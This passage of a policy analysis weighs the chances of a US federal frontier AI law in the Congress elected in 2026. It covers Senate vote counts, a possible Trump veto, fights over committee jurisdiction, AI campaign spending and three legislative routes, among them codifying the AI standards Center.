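In the outgoing Senate, Democrats would have needed 13 Republicans to end debate. Needing only four makes a deal much easier. At least four Republicans who will still be in the Senate worked on AI legislation in 2026: Hawley, Young, Cruz and Thune. But they worked on different bills, and a senator who supports Young's voluntary Center might well filibuster Hawley's mandatory testing.

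Democrats may not all vote together, either. If Sanders and two others rejected a bill as too weak, its sponsors would have 53 votes and need seven Republicans. If the sponsors strengthened the bill to win those three back, they might lose Republicans.

The Republicans most used to such compromises are also leaving. Fifteen Republican senators voted for the 2022 gun law, the closest precedent for Congress regulating a powerful industry after a shock. Only three of them will be in the next Senate: Young, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. The others have retired, lost or died. An AI bill will need fewer Republican votes than the gun law did, but fewer Republicans are likely to support it.

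A simple majority of senators could weaken the filibuster by changing how the Senate applies its rules. Democrats would gain little by doing this for an AI bill, because Trump could still veto it. Until his term ends in January 2029, the veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster to any bill he dislikes.

### What Trump might sign

Trump has apparently not said which of the frontier AI bills he would sign or veto. He has mostly asked Congress for other things, such as one national standard that overrides state laws and the use of the term "Super Intelligence" in statute. In September, Roll Call described him as still opposed to regulation. In the post where he called AI's dangers a hoax, he promised that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop AI during his term.

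Trump's aides haven't been much more specific. The September accord suggested only that writing its steps into law might make sense in time, and Sacks seemed content without a law. A bill that did so and also overrode state laws would be the easiest for Trump to accept. Yet none of the three newest frontier bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Leaving those laws in place makes the bills more attractive to Democrats, but overriding state laws is the one thing the White House has clearly asked for.

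Congress is unlikely to override a Trump veto on this. In the new Congress, supporters would need a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans. That doesn't look impossible, but members who back a bill often change their minds once their own party's president vetoes it. Around the end of 2025, Trump vetoed a Colorado water bill and a bill about tribal land in Florida. Both had passed easily, yet the House fell well short of overriding either veto.

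Absences would make an override easier but wouldn't help end a filibuster. If five Republicans who didn't want to defy Trump skipped a Senate override vote, 64 votes would be a two-thirds majority, and supporters would need eight Republicans instead of eleven.

Trump could also come to want a statute. If a court ruled that export controls don't cover online access to a model, the White House would need Congress to restore the power it used against Fable. Democrats could then offer that power in exchange for audits or court review. A serious AI incident might also lead Trump to want a statute, to show that he could respond.

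### The contest over committees

Before any of these votes, Democrats have to decide which committees will write the bills. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

In a letter dated November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to be majority leader, for a "day-one plan" covering outside evaluation of AI systems, cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for companies. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To help the Senate keep up, he proposed a Select Committee on AI that would "complement" the existing committees.

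Others had asked for something similar in September. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a bipartisan panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Gallego asked for one from the start of the new Congress, according to his office's release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. In the House, Lieu privately suggested a select committee to Democratic leaders, Solender reported. Van Hollen favored a joint House-Senate committee.

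Cruz objected to creating a select committee. He has an institutional reason to object, since AI standards and NIST fall under the Commerce Committee, which he chairs until January. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to succeed him, has the same interest and already has her own plan for auditing models before release.

Other committee chairs can also claim jurisdiction over AI bills. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls and has called Lutnick to testify on December 17 about Nvidia. The Judiciary Committee handles most liability questions, and the Armed Services Committee writes the defense bill. In the House, leaders can refer one bill to several committees, and a chair who feels bypassed can slow it down.

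The value of a new committee depends mostly on whether it can send bills to the floor. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend. The House's select committee on China is one of them, but it has drawn a good deal of attention to chip exports. A similar AI committee could hold hearings and demand documents from companies, but Commerce or another standing committee would write the law.

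Congress has given a joint committee more power before. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers and controlled almost all nuclear legislation for three decades. The committee gave Congress expertise in a dangerous new technology. But critics came to think it protected the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee with the same monopoly would be an obvious target for lobbyists.

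The House could create its committee in January by majority vote. Senators could filibuster a resolution to create one in their chamber, and a joint committee needs the approval of both chambers. A long dispute over any of these committees could use up the months when the new majority has the most momentum. If Democrats want a bill in 2027, they would do better to let Commerce start on it immediately and have a select committee investigate.

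### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent money in the midterms to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants a light national standard in place of state laws. Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helped found Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

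The results are weak evidence of whether this money worked. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans, so the Democratic victory wasn't a victory for either network. When one party gains nine Senate seats, most of its candidates in close races win no matter who pays for the advertisements. Groups also like to back likely winners, which makes them look more influential than they are. Primaries would be a fairer test because the candidates belong to the same party, but a researcher would still need to compare them with similar races where neither network spent much.

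AI came up in the campaigns. Newsweek reported that Sanders told CNN AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". But Sanders is not a neutral observer, and voters can care about an issue without basing their vote on it.

Campaign spending against one member of Congress can also influence others. In 2024 Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $40 million against Ohio's Democratic senator, Sherrod Brown, who lost. The next year, 18 Democratic senators voted for a cryptocurrency law that the industry wanted. Some supported it on its merits, but all must have known what had happened to Brown. He won a Senate seat again in November 2026, which may make such threats a little less frightening.

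The pressure will probably grow. Hashim and colleagues expected AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed the midterm spending. Members will therefore write any 2027 AI law while both networks prepare for the next campaign.

### Predictions and their wording

The published predictions closest to these votes give no probabilities. On September 10, people told Gold that the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill was the only viable option before 2027, but they were comparing it with other bills, and it could still fail. The Bloomberg report cited by AIAIAI.FYI on December 8 made a much stronger prediction about the chip controls, but it said only that Congress was "on track" to pass them.

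The odds of "a federal AI law" depend on what counts as one. If the defense bill becomes law with its chip controls, it could reasonably count as AI legislation, but it would not require developers to test frontier models. A law codifying the Center would fall in between, because it would create a legal basis for testing but not require any company to take part.

### Three routes to a law

Congress could pass a standalone frontier AI law, attach AI provisions to a must-pass bill, or settle for codifying the Center.

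| Route | Support required | What would raise its chances | What would lower them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone frontier bill | A House majority, at least four Republican senators and Trump | A deal on state laws, or an incident that changes Trump's mind | A veto threat, or a Democratic split |
| Attachment to a must-pass bill | Party leaders, the bill's negotiators, usually the relevant committees, and Trump | Short text that a committee has already approved | A chair's objection, or a push for a "clean" bill |
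| Codifying the Center | Broad support in both chambers and Trump | An early committee vote and White House backing | One senator's objection, or the addition of preemption |

A stand-alone bill could do the most, but it is the hardest to pass. House Democrats could approve one by spring 2027 without any Republican votes, if only to put pressure on the Senate. The bill would then need four Republican votes in the Senate, and those Republicans would probably ask for some preemption of state laws. Congress can still pass a major stand-alone technology bill, as it did with the cryptocurrency law, although Trump supported that one.

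The 2028 election could help or hurt the chances of a federal AI law. In essays for Transformer's series on the election, summarized by Hashim and colleagues, Moran urged Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. If more Republicans agreed with Moran, four votes would be within reach. But some Democrats may prefer to campaign against Trump's record on AI than to give him a law to sign, and once the presidential primaries start, Congress will have less time and less interest in compromise.

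The date of passage also affects which president carries out the law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. He might be more willing to sign it because he would hardly have to govern under it. Supporters would have to accept not knowing which president would carry out most of it.

An earlier test will come from the companies' accord, which commits its six signers to hiring an outside auditor by December 31. If any of them misses the deadline, sponsors can say that voluntary promises have failed. If all of them comply, opponents will say that no law is necessary, though sponsors could reply that the next step is to make the audits compulsory.

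**Attaching a measure to the defense bill** avoids some of these problems because a president who vetoes the bill also holds up military programs. Trump vetoed it anyway in 2020, and Congress overrode him. But negotiators generally want provisions that won't endanger the rest of the bill, which is why preemption failed as an attachment in 2025 and why the chip controls, which have support from both parties, have done better.

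The next defense bill would normally pass in December 2027. It would be a poor fit for a full law on frontier AI, since several committees would have to agree to the text and members would have little chance to amend it. Shorter provisions, such as incident reporting for the largest developers, would be more realistic. Sponsors would have a better chance if a committee approved their text by summer, before the negotiators begin choosing what to include. Spending bills are another option, but they usually fund an office for only a year at a time, so they suit the Center's budget better than lasting rules for companies.

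**Codifying the Center** is the most likely of the three. The Senate bill already has sponsors from both parties, as Senator Hickenlooper's office announced in February (*Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026), and Hickenlooper, Cantwell and Young will all be in the next Senate. House leaders could pass the bill under suspension of the rules if about 30 Republicans agreed, or by simple majority if they didn't.

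The Senate could approve a small AI bill by unanimous consent, but a senator might object to get a vote on something else. Leaders would then have to decide whether the bill was worth several days of floor time. If not, sponsors could try to add it to the defense bill, where a short text with little opposition would fit well.

Trump has no obvious reason to veto a bill that codifies the Center, since his administration chose to keep it. He might object if Democrats used their new majority to require published test results or protect the director from being fired. Those changes would do more for the Center's independence than codification alone, so Democrats will have to choose between a stronger Center and a bill that Trump is likely to sign.
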